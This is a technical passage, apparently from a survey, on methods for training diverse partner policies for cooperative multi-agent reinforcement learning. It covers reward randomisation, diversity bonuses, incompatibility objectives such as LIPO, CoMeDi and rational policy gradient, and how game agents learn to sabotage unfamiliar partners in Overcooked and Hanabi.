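In cooperative games, checkpoints add variety in skill more than in convention. MAZE aims for both by selecting which old partners to bring back. It keeps an archive of up to 20 partners and describes each one by its scores with the five current agents. It adds a new partner if its scores differ enough from those of the most similar archived partner, and otherwise keeps one of the two at random. MAZE then sorts the archive into five groups and draws one good partner from each. This step improved the average rank from 2.50 to 1.38.

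### A rotating cast

Policies trained by the same learning algorithm may share tendencies that come from the algorithm. LeRoy and Kolb (2025), in *IPPO Learns the Game, Not the Team*, therefore gave every agent three policies, one trained with PPO, one with DQN and one with A2C. At the start of each episode, their method, Rotating Policy Training, draws one of the three for each agent. The method resembles the ensembles of Lowe and colleagues but doesn't require teammates to use matching policies.

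The test game has two drones that chase moving targets and two observers that help the drones see the targets. The evaluation after training used only the PPO policies. The baseline was independent PPO, in which each agent has one PPO policy and all the agents learn at the same time. Each policy trained for three million steps, so the rotating version needed nine million steps in total, three times as many as the baseline.

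LeRoy and Kolb then replaced a randomly chosen teammate with a policy trained by a fourth algorithm, double DQN, which no agent had met. The rotating version averaged 174.52 points and the baseline 129.38, with standard deviations of 180.29 and 153.70. LeRoy and Kolb conclude that the difference is not significant because the standard deviations are large and overlap. But the standard deviations measure how much scores vary between episodes. With more than about 110 episodes per method, a 45-point gap would be too large to explain by chance variation between episodes. Only training with more seeds could show whether the gap would also appear if the training were repeated.

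The baseline had scored 125.06 with its own teammates, so its score did not drop when the unfamiliar one joined. Separately trained policies apparently have little mismatch in this game, so rotating partners during training can improve very little. LeRoy and Kolb suggest that teammates who are still learning already provide enough variety, because their behaviour keeps changing. That variety is not enough in the corridor, where two walkers who learn together also see each other change but still end up with a convention that fails with half of all strangers.

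## Changing the reward or rewarding different behaviour

When extra random seeds keep producing the same solution, there are two other ways to get different policies. One is to train on altered versions of the reward and return to the original at the end. The other is to keep the original reward and add a bonus for behaving differently from the other policies in the set.

### Training on altered rewards

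Tang and colleagues call the first approach reward randomisation. It has four steps.

1. Draw N altered rewards at random.
2. Train a separate joint policy on each of them with ordinary policy gradient.
3. Let every finished joint policy play the original game, and keep the one that scores highest there.
4. Train that joint policy further on the original reward (fine-tuning).

Fine-tuning matters because a policy that suits an altered game may not be an equilibrium in the original one. Before fine-tuning starts, the critic trains alone on the original reward for a while, because it has learned to predict the altered reward and its errors would distort the policy's updates.

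In the stag hunt, the reward consists of four payoffs, so altering it means drawing four new numbers. Theorem 2 of the paper assumes that the program draws each payoff evenly from −1 to 1 and each hunter's starting probability of hunting the stag evenly from 0 to 1. The chance that at least one of N runs finds the stag solution is then

$$P(\text{stag found}) \geq 1 - 0.6^N$$

Six runs give a 95% chance and ten give 99%. These chances don't depend on the loss that a lone stag hunter suffers in the original game, whereas training with the original reward requires at least 153 runs when that loss is 100.

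We can see why this works by sorting the altered games according to when the stag gives a higher reward than the hare. There are four kinds, all equally likely.

| The stag pays more than the hare | Where the two hunters end up |
|---|---|
| Whatever the partner does | Both hunt the stag |
| Only if the partner hunts the stag | Both hunt the stag in half the runs, both take the hare in the other half |
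| Only if the partner takes the hare | One hunts the stag, the other takes the hare |
| Never | Both take the hare |

Runs reach the stag every time in a quarter of the games and half the time in another quarter. With exact gradients, the chance per run is therefore 3/8, or 37.5%, slightly below the 40% that the theorem implies. The proof counts a run as a success if both hunters' probabilities of hunting the stag rise at the start, but in the third kind of game they can both rise at first and then separate. At 37.5% per run, the chance that at least one run reaches the stag is 94% with six runs and 96% with seven, which hardly changes the comparison with ordinary training.

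Tang and colleagues also applied the method to the ten-round stag hunt, where ordinary training earned a combined 20 points out of a possible 80. Hunters trained on a reward that gave 4 for hunting the stag together and nothing for anything else earned 74.8 in the original game without fine-tuning. Another altered reward gave the hunters points only when they chose differently, and the resulting pair scored −470 in the original game. Most altered rewards produce policies that are useless in the original game, so the method has to score every resulting policy there.

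### Results in the grid games and Agar.io

In Monster-Hunt, two agents share a five-by-five grid with two apples and a monster that walks towards the nearer agent. An apple gives 2 points. Catching the monster together gives each agent 5, and an agent that meets it alone loses 2. Reward randomisation found a strategy with a higher reward than six other methods did, including parallel training with different seeds, sharing the reward between the agents, and two exploration methods. One altered reward gave 5 for a joint catch, nothing for apples and 2 for meeting the monster alone. Agents trained with it often learned to stand together in one square and wait for the monster. Occasionally they learned the best strategy, which is to meet and then walk towards the monster together. After fine-tuning, the agents found the best strategy every time.

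In Escalation, both agents score a point when they step onto a lit square together, and a neighbouring square then lights up. If only one steps onto it, that agent loses 0.9 points for every step they have taken together. Setting the penalty to zero during training was enough to produce the best strategy, again without fine-tuning.

The larger test was the two-player version of Agar.io, in which a player can either help its partner hunt or eat its partner. Players lose points for losing mass in the standard setting but not in the aggressive one. Tang and colleagues varied the bonus for eating the other player and how much the two shared their rewards.

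| Training method | Standard setting | Aggressive setting |
|---|---|---|
| One ordinary run | 1.1 | 3.6 |
| One run with a bonus for reaching unfamiliar situations | 2.8 | 3.2 |
| Best of several ordinary runs | 3.8 | 3.3 |
| Best altered reward, before fine-tuning | 3.8 | 6.0 |
| Best altered reward, after fine-tuning | 4.3 | 8.9 |

In the standard setting, the best of several ordinary runs matched the best altered reward, and fine-tuning added only half a point. The method helped much more in the aggressive setting, where ordinary runs almost never cooperated, however many seeds they used. The best altered reward removed the bonus for eating the other player, which let the two players learn to hunt together. With the bonus restored, they kept hunting together and also took turns feeding parts of themselves to each other, which carries no penalty in this setting. Each result is an average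 of only three repeats, but the standard deviations were 0.5 or less in all but one case, so the gap in the aggressive setting is far larger than the noise.

### What reward randomisation assumes

The method needs a reward of the form

$$R(s,a_1,a_2) = \phi(s,a_1,a_2)^{\top} w$$

Here φ is a short list of game events and w gives the points for each. In Monster-Hunt, φ records catching the monster together, getting an apple and meeting the monster alone, and the original w is (5, 2, −2). The program keeps φ fixed and draws each number in w at random between −5 and 5.

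Many games have rewards like this because their designers award points for events. If the only reward is for winning, w is a single number, and changing its size doesn't change which strategy is best. The practitioner then has to think of other events to reward. Even in Agar.io, Tang and colleagues chose by hand which two parts of the reward to vary. To avoid separate runs, they also trained one network that received w as an input, but it behaved almost the same whatever w was.

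Yu, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased*, altered rewards to produce training partners rather than to find a better solution. In an Overcooked kitchen that accepts onion soup and tomato soup but keeps the tomatoes far away, a set of self-play policies all learned to cook only onion soup. An agent trained with these policies ignored a partner who was fetching tomatoes and spoiled the soup by adding onions. Yu and colleagues therefore gave one cook in each pair a random reward for events such as picking up an ingredient, while the other cook kept the game's own reward. Many of these random rewards produced the same behaviour, so the program started with one policy and repeatedly added the one whose event counts differed most from those already chosen.

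### Rewarding different trajectories

Methods of the second kind leave the game's reward alone and train the whole set on

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} J(\pi_i) + \alpha\, D(\pi_1,\dots,\pi_n)$$

where J is the expected return, D measures how different the n policies are, and α sets how much the difference counts. The methods differ mainly in their choice of D.

Lupu, Cui and colleagues (2021), in *Trajectory Diversity for Zero-Shot Coordination*, compare trajectories, which are complete records of the states and actions in one game. Their measure is based on the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

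$$\mathrm{JSD} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi_i}\left[\log\frac{\pi_i(\tau)}{\bar\pi(\tau)}\right]$$

π_i(τ) is the product of the probabilities that policy i gives to the actions in trajectory τ, and π̄(τ) is the average of this product over all n policies. The measure is large if one can tell from the record of a game which policy played it. It is 0 when all the policies are identical and log n when no two of them could produce the same trajectory.

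Lupu and colleagues tested their diversity term on a game in which one player picks a row of a ten-by-ten table, the other picks a column, and both receive the number in that cell. Ten cells give the full reward of 1. Two of them are in the same column, so a player who always picks that column does equally well whichever of the two rows the partner picks. The other eight each require one particular row and column. They trained 50 pairs of policies, and for each pair a third policy that learned to play well with both. With the diversity term, the third policies all found the shared column and scored perfectly in cross-play. Without it, they did only slightly better than chance, like policies trained alone.

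The gain was smaller in Hanabi. Ordinary Other-Play agents scored 23.65 in cross-play, and agents trained with a set of Other-Play partners scored 23.66, so using a set of partners didn't help by itself. Adding the diversity term raised the cross-play score to 24.09, compared with 24.22 in self-play.

The divergence reaches its maximum too easily. Suppose two cooks each repeat a fixed sequence of 400 moves, and the two sequences differ in only one move. Their trajectories never match, so the divergence is log 2, the highest value for two policies and the same score as for two cooks who divide the work in completely different ways. Lupu and colleagues therefore add a discount that makes the comparison more local. Depending on its value, the comparison ranges from whole trajectories to single steps.

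The discount can create a new error. *Iteratively Learn Diverse Strategies with State Distance Information* (Fu, Du and colleagues, 2023) compares three routes across a five-by-five grid, two that zigzag close to the diagonal and one that follows the edge. Measured over whole trajectories, the difference between the two zigzag routes is log 2, the same as between a zigzag route and the edge route. Measured over single steps, it is 1/2 between the two zigzag routes but only 1/8 between a zigzag route and the edge route.

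### The entropy of the average policy

Zhao, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Maximum Entropy Population-Based Training for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination*, use a measure that is cheaper to compute. For each state, they average the action probabilities of all n policies and take the entropy of the result:

$$\mathrm{PE}(s) = -\sum_a \bar\pi(a\mid s)\log\bar\pi(a\mid s), \qquad \bar\pi(a\mid s)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\pi_i(a\mid s)$$

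In training, each policy receives a bonus of −α log π̄(a | s) for every action, where π̄ is the average policy, so the bonus is larger for actions that the set as a whole rarely takes. Zhao and colleagues first considered comparing every pair of policies, but the number of pairs grows with the square of the set's size, and their pairwise measure becomes infinite when one policy never takes an action that another does. The entropy of the average policy has neither problem, and they prove that it is never larger than the pairwise measure.

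The average policy of a set can have high entropy even if the set doesn't contain different strategies. Its entropy is the average entropy of the individual policies plus a term for how far each one is from the average. In the corridor, a walker who always keeps left and one who always keeps right have an average policy with the maximum entropy, log 2, but so do two walkers who each choose a side by tossing a coin.

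The paper's figures suggest that this happened. In the Overcooked kitchen Counter Circuit, the entropy was 0.988 without the bonus and 1.791 at the two largest values of α. Cooks have six actions, so the entropy can be at most log 6, or 1.792, which the set would reach if every cook acted uniformly at random. The paper's demonstration video shows five pairs of cooks. Five policies that always chose the same action in a given state could reach at most log 5, or 1.61, so part of the measured entropy must come from cooks acting randomly. Random cooks are somewhat useful as training partners, but they add no conventions to the set.

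### A volume instead of a sum of distances

A simpler idea is to add up the distances between all pairs of policies. The trouble is that a set can score well by splitting into a few groups of near copies. Parker-Holder, Pacchiano and colleagues (2020), in *Effective Diversity in Population Based Reinforcement Learning*, propose a determinant instead. They describe each policy by the actions it takes in a sample of states, and calculate the similarity of every pair:

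$$K_{ij}=\exp\left(-\frac{\lVert\phi_i-\phi_j\rVert^2}{2l^2}\right), \qquad \mathrm{Div}=\det(K)$$

φ_i is the description of policy i, and l sets how far apart two policies must be to count as different. Two identical policies have a similarity of 1, and very different ones have a similarity near 0. Geometrically, the determinant measures the volume that the policies span together, which shrinks to nothing if any two of them coincide.

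Take three cooks and describe each by the share of its time that it spends on onions, with l = 0.5.

| Shares of time on onions | Sum of distances | Sum of squared distances | Determinant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0.5, 1 | 2 | 1.50 | 0.35 |
| 0, 0.9, 1 | 2 | 1.82 | 0.03 |
| 0, 1, 1 | 2 | 2.00 | 0 |

Moving the middle cook closer to one specialist takes it further from the other by the same amount, so the sum of distances stays the same. The sum of squared distances is highest when two of the cooks are identical. Of these three measures, only the determinant is higher for three different cooks than for a set with two identical ones.

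The determinant doesn't set how much weight diversity should get relative to reward. If the weight is too large, policies sacrifice good behaviour to be different, and if it is too small, they stay alike. Parker-Holder and colleagues let the program switch between weights of 0 and 0.5 during training, favouring whichever has more often led to higher reward. Their experiments used single-agent tasks. When Fu and colleagues tried the method on simulated football with four policies, it found 3.0 distinct strategies in a small scenario, compared with 2.7 when only the random seeds differed. In two full-sized scenarios, it needed more than the 24 GB of graphics memory they had.

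### Training all at once or one after another

The three measures above apply to policies that train at the same time. The alternative is to train one policy to completion, freeze it, and train the next to differ from it. The third must then differ from the first two, and so on.

Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2022) argue in *Continuously Discovering Novel Strategies via Reward-Switching Policy Optimization* that a constant diversity bonus can lead a policy to a point that is not a local optimum of the original reward. Their method, RSPO, therefore rewards difference only when it is lacking. After each game, RSPO calculates how likely every earlier policy would have been to take the same actions. If the game was unlikely enough under all of them, the new policy learns from the original reward. Otherwise RSPO ignores that reward and rewards the policy for actions that the earlier policies it resembles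 would rarely take. Once the policy is different enough from its predecessors, it learns only from the original reward.

The method found the best strategy in the stag-hunt games without anyone choosing which rewards to alter. On a hard StarCraft map, it found six visibly different winning strategies in six rounds.

Training in sequence could give worse results, because the first policy may rule out several good ones. Fu and colleagues prove that if simultaneous training finds M policies that are all at least δ apart, training in sequence with a minimum distance of δ/2 achieves at least the same total return. By the triangle inequality, a policy already chosen can be closer than δ/2 to at most one of the M policies, since two policies that close to it would be less than δ apart. When the third policy is trained, for example, the two earlier ones rule out at most two of the M. At least one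 of the best three is therefore still available, so the new policy scores at least as well as the third-best of the M. The proof assumes that each round finds the best available policy, and it applies only to distance measures that obey the triangle inequality, which the measure used in RSPO doesn't.

In practice, training the policies in sequence worked better than training them simultaneously. With four policies and four landmarks to find, simultaneous training found 2.0 landmarks on average and sequential training found 3.5. With five of each, the averages were 2.2 and 4.5. Simultaneous training did worse than chance, since policies that each picked a landmark at random would find on average 2.7 of four landmarks and 3.4 of five. Fu and colleagues explain that training several policies under mutual constraints either diverges or converges very slowly unless the policies explore little.

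SIPO trains policies in sequence and measures how far the states each new policy visits are from those visited by earlier policies. It also adjusts the weight on diversity automatically, raising it while the new policy is too close to an earlier one. The table shows the number of different passing routes among four football policies, averaged over three repeats.

| Football scenario | Plain seeds | RSPO | SIPO |
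|---|---|---|---|
| Three attackers against one defender | 2.7 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| Counter-attack, full teams | 1.7 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| Corner kick, full teams | 2.0 | 1.6 | 3.0 |

Training with different random seeds alone beat RSPO in two of the three scenarios and came close to SIPO in the smallest. SIPO's advantage was clearer with ten policies in that scenario, where it found 5.7 routes to RSPO's 2.3. The automatic weight was essential, because with a fixed weight SIPO found one route in the smallest scenario and failed to converge in the other two. A simultaneous version of SIPO found 2.7 routes in the smallest scenario and ran out of memory in the others. Sequential training takes longer because the runs can't go in parallel, but the practitioner doesn't have to fix the number of policies in advance.

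### Repulsive PPO

A method from October 2026 goes back to training all the policies at once. Hedayatian, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Repulsive Population Policy Gradients for Behaviorally Diverse Reinforcement Learning*, start from the objective

$$S = \sum_{n} f_n - \sum_{i<j}\sqrt{f_i f_j}\;\exp\left(-\frac{\lVert b_i-b_j\rVert^2}{\ell^2}\right)$$

where f is a policy's return and b describes its behaviour with a few numbers that the practitioner has chosen. Two policies incur a penalty if they behave alike, and the penalty is larger if both are good. The researchers show that each policy can follow this objective with ordinary policy gradient on a modified reward.

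The exact version was unstable. If four equally good policies behave identically, each can raise S by performing worse, because the penalty shrinks faster than the policy's return. Hedayatian and colleagues therefore always give the task reward its full weight and limit the incentive to behave differently.

The evidence is single-agent, so it bears on finding better solutions and not on coping with partners. In the Atari game Seaquest, the player steers a submarine, and b recorded where in the water the policy played. The researchers trained eight policies at a time and repeated this five times. All of the independently trained policies patrolled near the sea floor. With repulsion, the policies spread over different depths, and in four of the five repeats the best one worked just below the surface and outscored every independent policy. None of the forty independent runs found this strategy,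 which suggests that the chance per run is below about 7%, so finding it with more seeds would probably take dozens of runs. However, the researchers had included depth in the description of behaviour, which helped the method.

Repulsion usually lowers the average quality of the set. On simulated robots, policies that the method pushed towards unusual ways of walking were often slower, although the best policy in each set performed close to the best independent policy.

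### Different movements, one strategy

Every method that rewards difference has the same weakness, because two policies can act differently and still follow the same strategy. Fu and colleagues give the example of an idle football player far behind the attack. If the player moves at random, a measure based on actions counts the team as new, though the attack hasn't changed.

*Policy Diversity for Cooperative Agents* (Tan, Tian and Denoyer, 2023) found the same problem in a small shooting game in which two agents attack a stronger enemy. They trained one team to use only guns and another to use only bombs, but the two teams moved along similar paths. The distance between the paths was 1.28 for the first agent and 0.80 for the second. Their method, which penalises selected agents for choosing the same actions as in earlier policies, raised the distances to between 2.4 and 4.4.

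Longer distances between paths don't guarantee a new strategy either, since cooks can take different routes to do the same job. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) points out that measures of statistical difference have this fault because they ignore the task reward. Measuring the distance between states, as SIPO does, solves the problem of the idle footballer's random moves but not that of the cooks' routes, because the cooks are in different places.

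Hedayatian and colleagues encountered the weakness when they trained sets of five language models to solve mathematics problems and rewarded differences in how the solutions looked, such as the use of program code or mathematical notation. Accuracy fell by about one percentage point, and a simple classifier could identify which of the five models had written a solution about 82% of the time, compared with 20% by guessing. But the models differed mostly in presentation and much less in how they solved the problems.

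To avoid this weakness, some methods treat policies as different when they fail to cooperate with each other, and Teiletche and colleagues have their language model write partners that do different things in the game.

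## Training policies that cannot cooperate with one another

If two pairs of cooks swap partners and their scores stay the same, the differences between the pairs don't matter for cooperation. If the scores drop sharply, the pairs follow different conventions. Several methods build this test into training by rewarding each policy for doing well with its own partner and badly with the partners of the other policies.

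### Self-play minus cross-play

Charakorn, Manoonpong and Dilokthanakul (2023), in *Generating Diverse Cooperative Agents by Learning Incompatible Policies*, call their method LIPO, short for Learning Incompatible Policies. Each joint policy A in the set maximises

$$J_{SP}(\pi_A) - \lambda \max_{\pi_B \neq \pi_A} J_{XP}(\pi_A,\pi_B)$$

J_SP is A's return in self-play, J_XP is the return when one player comes from A and the other from B, and λ sets the weight on incompatibility. The maximum selects the policy in the set that A works best with. Without the maximum, A could copy one member of the set and still be rewarded for failing with the rest.

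Suppose that in one finished run of the XOR game, agent 1 always plays A and agent 2 always plays B. With λ = 0.5 and cross-play averaged over the two seat orders, a second run scores as follows.

| Second run | Self-play | Cross-play with the first run | Objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same convention | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Opposite convention | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Both agents toss a coin | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

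The new term also makes the second run less likely to copy the first. As before, let p and q be the probabilities that agents 1 and 2 of the second run play A. The slopes are now 1 − 2q − λ/2 in p and 1 − 2p + λ/2 in q, so the gap p − q changes at the rate 2(p − q) − λ. The second run copies the first only if the gap starts above λ/2. This is true of half of all starting points with no cross-play term, but only one in eight with λ = 1. The run that started at (0.6, 0.3) and ended at (1, 0) under ordinary training would end at (0, 1) with λ = 1.

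*Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* arrives at almost the same objective by asking how much a new convention would help if every unfamiliar partner could play with whichever policy in the set suited it best. Adding convention n to a set D raises the average score by at least

$$p(\pi_n)\left[J(\pi_n,\pi_n) - \max_{\pi^*\in D} J(\pi_n,\pi^*)\right]$$

where p(π_n) is the probability of meeting a partner who plays that convention. The bracket is the LIPO objective with λ = 1. The factor in front matters as well, because a convention that no partner ever uses adds nothing, however incompatible it is.

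The paper tests the idea on Blind Bandits, a game in which two players each make a few left-or-right moves without seeing the other's. Many conventions lead to one outcome, S, and are all compatible with one another, while only one convention leads to the other outcome, G. A method that rewards different action probabilities typically produced variants of S. Subtracting cross-play scores at full weight gives every additional S policy a net score of 0, and the second policy trained this way consistently settled on G.

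### Why incompatible policies cannot be similar

Charakorn and colleagues prove that incompatible policies are not similar. To see why, suppose policy B makes the same choice as policy A with probability at least 1 − δ in every situation. If one member of the A pair is replaced with its counterpart from B, a game of H steps goes exactly as before with probability at least 1 − Hδ. If the game has 400 steps and δ is 1 in 10,000, the swap changes at most 4% of games, so it can't halve the average score. A large drop therefore means the policies differ by more than δ in some situation.

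But policies can act very differently and still be compatible, like the cooks with their two routes, and LIPO doesn't reward that kind of difference. To get some of this variety too, Charakorn and colleagues give each policy a random number as input and reward it when the number affects its behaviour.

In a version of the landmark game, four LIPO policies found all four landmarks. In a version of Overcooked with several recipes, one run produced eight policies, but two preferred tomato and carrot salad and two preferred chopped lettuce, so the method reduced duplicates without eliminating them. For larger teams, *n-LIPO* (Charakorn, Manoonpong and Dilokthanakul, 2025) trains the members of each team to be compatible with one another and incompatible with other teams. The method found several ways to win a StarCraft task with a single goal.

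### Sabotage

The proof guarantees only that two policies differ in some situation. That situation may never come up when each policy plays with its own partner.

*Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* gives an example of a handshake, an opening move that reveals whether a cook is playing with the partner it trained with. At the start of a game, the cook puts a plate in an odd place. Its training partner picks the plate up, while any other partner ignores it and carries on fetching onions. If the plate hasn't moved, the cook spoils the game, perhaps by doing nothing until time runs out. The handshake takes only a moment in self-play but brings the cross-play score close to zero, even if the two pairs would otherwise cook in exactly the same way.

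The reward favours sabotaging outsiders. In the Cramped Room kitchen, a good pair scores 240. With λ = 0.25, a second pair that scores 240 both together and with members of the first pair has an objective of 240 − 60 = 180. A pair that cooks equally well together but ruins every game with outsiders has an objective of almost 240. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* trained cooks to minimise cross-play scores in this kitchen, and they scored 240 in self-play and 1.25 in cross-play. In recordings, cooks paired with an outsider stood in front of the plate dispenser so that their partner couldn't finish a dish.

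Saboteurs make poor training partners because, as *Minimum Coverage Sets for Training Robust Ad Hoc Teamwork Agents* points out, an agent that trains with one gets a high return only if it happens to repeat the exact actions of the saboteur's own partner. Charakorn and colleagues warn that LIPO policies may be unsuitable for playing with people, although they expected an adaptive agent trained with such policies to learn to comply with its partner.

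In *Adversarial Diversity in Hanabi*, Cui, Lupu and colleagues (2023) measured sabotage in the card game using four existing agents. Rank Bot favours hints about numbers, Color Bot favours hints about colours, Clone Bot learned from human games, and OBL was trained with a method called off-belief learning. For each agent, they trained adversaries, meaning agents with an opposing style of play, in two ways. In the simplest, the adversary played with itself in three quarters of games and with the existing agent in the rest, where the points it scored counted as losses. The other was a new method, ADVERSITY. The table shows two adversaries of Rank Bot, with scores out of 25 averaged over the two seat orders.

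| Partner | Simple adversary of Rank Bot | ADVERSITY adversary of Rank Bot |
|---|---|---|
| Itself | 23.7 | 24.3 |
| Rank Bot | 0.0 | 2.2 |
| Color Bot | 1.1 | 19.8 |
| Clone Bot | 0.8 | 9.9 |
| OBL | 0.5 | 20.5 |

The simple adversary was trained only to fail with Rank Bot, but it failed with every policy except itself. In the cross-play matrix, a saboteur has a high score on the diagonal and low scores along the rest of its row and column. A policy with a very rigid convention can produce the same pattern, so the matrix alone doesn't prove sabotage. Saboteurs also don't always fail with other policies. Of the 22 pairings between a simple adversary and a different policy, 19 scored below 2 and three scored between 8 and 11.

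In recorded games, Cui and colleagues counted how often an adversary played a card that it knew from earlier hints was unplayable. Simple adversaries did this 1.1 to 2.4 times per game with the agents they had trained against, and 1.6 times with other agents. ADVERSITY adversaries did so at most 0.1 times per game, about as often as an ordinary agent does through error or a risky play. A team loses the game after three mistakes, and the simple adversaries averaged 2.67 per game.

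### Hiding the partner's identity in Hanabi

A policy can sabotage only if it can tell from the game so far that its points count as losses. ADVERSITY removes that information by choosing the partner again at every turn.

1. With probability λ, it assumes that the existing agent made all the earlier moves. It draws a set of hidden cards that would fit that assumption, applies the adversary's move there, lets the existing agent reply, and counts the points as losses.
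2. Otherwise, it draws hidden cards that would fit a simpler version of the adversary, lets the adversary itself reply, and counts the points normally.

The real game then continues as if neither had happened. Either case can follow from the same history, so the adversary can't tell from the history whether points will help or hurt. Its best strategy is to find moves that copies of itself understand and the existing agent misreads.

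To stop the adversary from inventing arbitrary codes, the method also trains a hierarchy of seven versions. The lowest treats all earlier moves as random, so a hint carries only its literal information. Each higher version interprets earlier moves as if the version below it had made them. λ starts at 0.25 and falls by 0.08 per version until it reaches 0, so the highest versions train with no pressure to be different, but they remain incompatible with the existing agent.

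| Existing agent | Adversary's self-play | Adversary with the existing agent | Adversaries from different seeds | The same, simple method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank Bot | 24.22 | 1.94 | 24.09 | 0.64 |
| Color Bot | 24.03 | 2.98 | 10.93 | 1.36 |
| Clone Bot | 23.94 | 7.48 | 21.38 | 6.22 |
| OBL | 24.11 | 9.07 | 8.33 | 3.39 |

Three separately trained adversaries of Rank Bot played almost perfectly together, and all used colour hints to mark playable cards. This suggests that they had found a real alternative to number hints. The evidence is weaker for Color Bot and OBL, whose adversaries differed a lot between seeds.

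The method needs a game in which players take turns, see each other's moves and lack some information. It does not apply to Overcooked, where both cooks see everything, because there is no hidden information to redraw. Cui and colleagues also say that the method takes so much computing that producing a large set of policies is hard.

### Mixed-play

*Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* presents CoMeDi (Cross-play optimized, Mixed-play enforced Diversity), a remedy for games without hidden information. CoMeDi trains conventions one after another, using three kinds of game for each. In self-play, the new policy maximises its score with its own partner. In cross-play, it minimises its score with the most compatible earlier convention. In mixed-play, the program picks each action at random from self-play or cross-play until a randomly chosen step, and the policy learns nothing from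 these actions. From that step on, the policy plays with its own partner and learns to maximise its score.

In the kitchen, some mixed-play games reach the moment when the plate has not moved, and the cook then has to make soup with its own partner. An unmoved plate no longer shows that the partner is an outsider, so stopping work there costs points. The full objective is

$$J_{SP}(\pi_n) - \alpha\,J_{XP}(\pi_n,\pi^*) + \beta\,J_{MP}(\pi_n,\pi^*)$$

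where π* is the most compatible earlier convention, J_MP is the return in mixed-play, and α and β are weights.

The paper shows the effect of β in the game Balance Beam, where two players stand on a line with five positions and both must move at every step. They score by landing on the same position, and a step off the line ends the game with a large loss. The first convention scored 2.0 in self-play, 1.37 with a scripted partner that leaned right and 0.38 with one that leaned left, so a useful second convention would work well with the left-leaning partner.

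| β | Self-play | Cross-play with the first convention | Cross-play games with a step off the line | Score with the left-leaning partner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.62 | −0.39 | 16% | 1.13 |
| 0.25 | 1.81 | 0.10 | 0% | 1.27 |
| 0.5 | 2.00 | 0.20 | 0% | 1.38 |
| 1 | 1.90 | 0.63 | 0% | 1.23 |

Without mixed-play, the second convention had the lowest cross-play score and would have looked the most diverse, but agents playing it sometimes jumped off the beam. With too much mixed-play, it drifted back towards the first convention and achieved a perfect score with it in 24% of games. The practitioner has to find an amount of mixed-play between these extremes, which is harder without scripted partners to test against.

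The paper also trained one agent on each set and had 25 people play with the agents in the Coordination Ring kitchen. The agent trained on CoMeDi's conventions averaged 3.68, against 2.48 for the agent trained on conventions without mixed-play and 2.08 for ordinary self-play. People paired with an expert human averaged 3.25. Only three of the eight conventions in the set were the closest match to anyone's play, and 20 of the 25 people were closest to the first, which came from plain self-play. CoMeDi's results were more mixed in comparisons by Teiletche and colleagues.

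These methods also need a lot of data. In LIPO, every policy has to play with every other one throughout training, and CoMeDi adds mixed-play games to its cross-play. A sequence of eight conventions requires 28 cross-pairings, because each convention plays with all the earlier ones. Loo, Trivedi and Meghjani (2025), in *Efficient Generation of Diverse Cooperative Agents with World Models*, replace most of the real games with simulated ones from a single learned model of the environment. The simulated self-play games can start from states reached in cross-play, which serves the same purpose as mixed-play. Loo and colleagues found that the number of real game steps then grew only in proportion to the size of the set, and that the policies were about as varied as those from earlier methods.

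### Rational policy gradient

Mixed-play and ADVERSITY both work by confusing the policy about who its partner is. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* argues that this can't be enough, because sabotage is possible even in a game where there is nothing to observe. Take a game with one simultaneous move and a shared reward:

| | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 1 | 0.9 | 0 |
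| **B** | 0 | −1 | 1 |

The good conventions are "A, C" and "B, E", which score 1 in self-play and 0 in cross-play. D is worse than C whatever the partner does. If a set already contains "B, E", a second pair that plays "A, D" scores 0.9 in self-play and averages −0.5 in cross-play over the two seat orders. Its objective is 0.9 + 0.5λ, which is higher than the objective of 1 for "A, C" when λ exceeds 0.2. Mixed-play has no earlier states to mix in a one-move game, so it only adds weight to self-play. With α and β both at 1, "A, D" still has the higher objective, 2.3 compared with 2.

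The remedy is a rule about which policies may enter the set at all. A policy must be a best response to at least one partner that could exist:

$$\max_{\pi_i} O_i(\pi_1,\dots,\pi_m) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \pi_i \in \mathrm{BR}(\pi') \text{ for some partner } \pi'$$

O is any training objective, such as self-play return minus cross-play return, and BR(π′) is the set of best responses to π′. The rule excludes D, because D is not the best choice with any partner, and leaves "A, C" and "B, E".

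Checking every possible partner is impossible, so rational policy gradient (RPG) gives each policy a training partner called a manipulator. The policy is trained only to score well with its partners. The manipulator learns to play so that the policy, by adapting to it, becomes incompatible with the other policies in the set. To do this, the program computes how the manipulator's behaviour would change the policy's next update, and how the updated policies would then score in self-play and cross-play. It discards the manipulators after training. The repulsive method of Hedayatian and colleagues is also abbreviated RPG but works differently.

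A policy trained only with its manipulator could still fail with other partners because they create unfamiliar situations. Training therefore also rewards each policy, with a small weight, for scoring well with the other policies in the set. The paper recommends weights of 0.05 to 0.1 for finding different conventions and 0.1 to 0.2 for making policies robust. At higher weights, the manipulators lose their influence.

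| Cramped Room | Self-play | Cross-play |
|---|---|---|
| Minimising cross-play, no remedy | 240 | 1.25 |
| CoMeDi | 220 | 2 |
| Minimising cross-play with rational policy gradient | 240 | 240 |

CoMeDi's cooks also blocked the plate dispenser. In STORM, another game, two agents collect red and green coins and score when they meet with matching colours. Rational policy gradient produced two policies, one that preferred red and one that preferred green. When paired, they responded to the mismatch by switching to collect a matching coin, which earned part of the reward. CoMeDi drove the cross-play score to zero, and when the researchers added a square that took points from both players, its agents went there on purpose in cross-play.

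The paper concludes that Cramped Room has very little genuine diversity, but another of its experiments shows that the kitchen allows two conflicting habits. The researchers took a fixed self-play cook that scored 240 and used a manipulator to find a sensible partner that did badly with it. The cook relied on both players circling the kitchen clockwise, the new partner went counterclockwise, and together they scored 4.6. The policies in the table probably score 240 together because training with each other taught them to give way. That makes them robust as final products, but they offer an adaptive agent little variety as partners.

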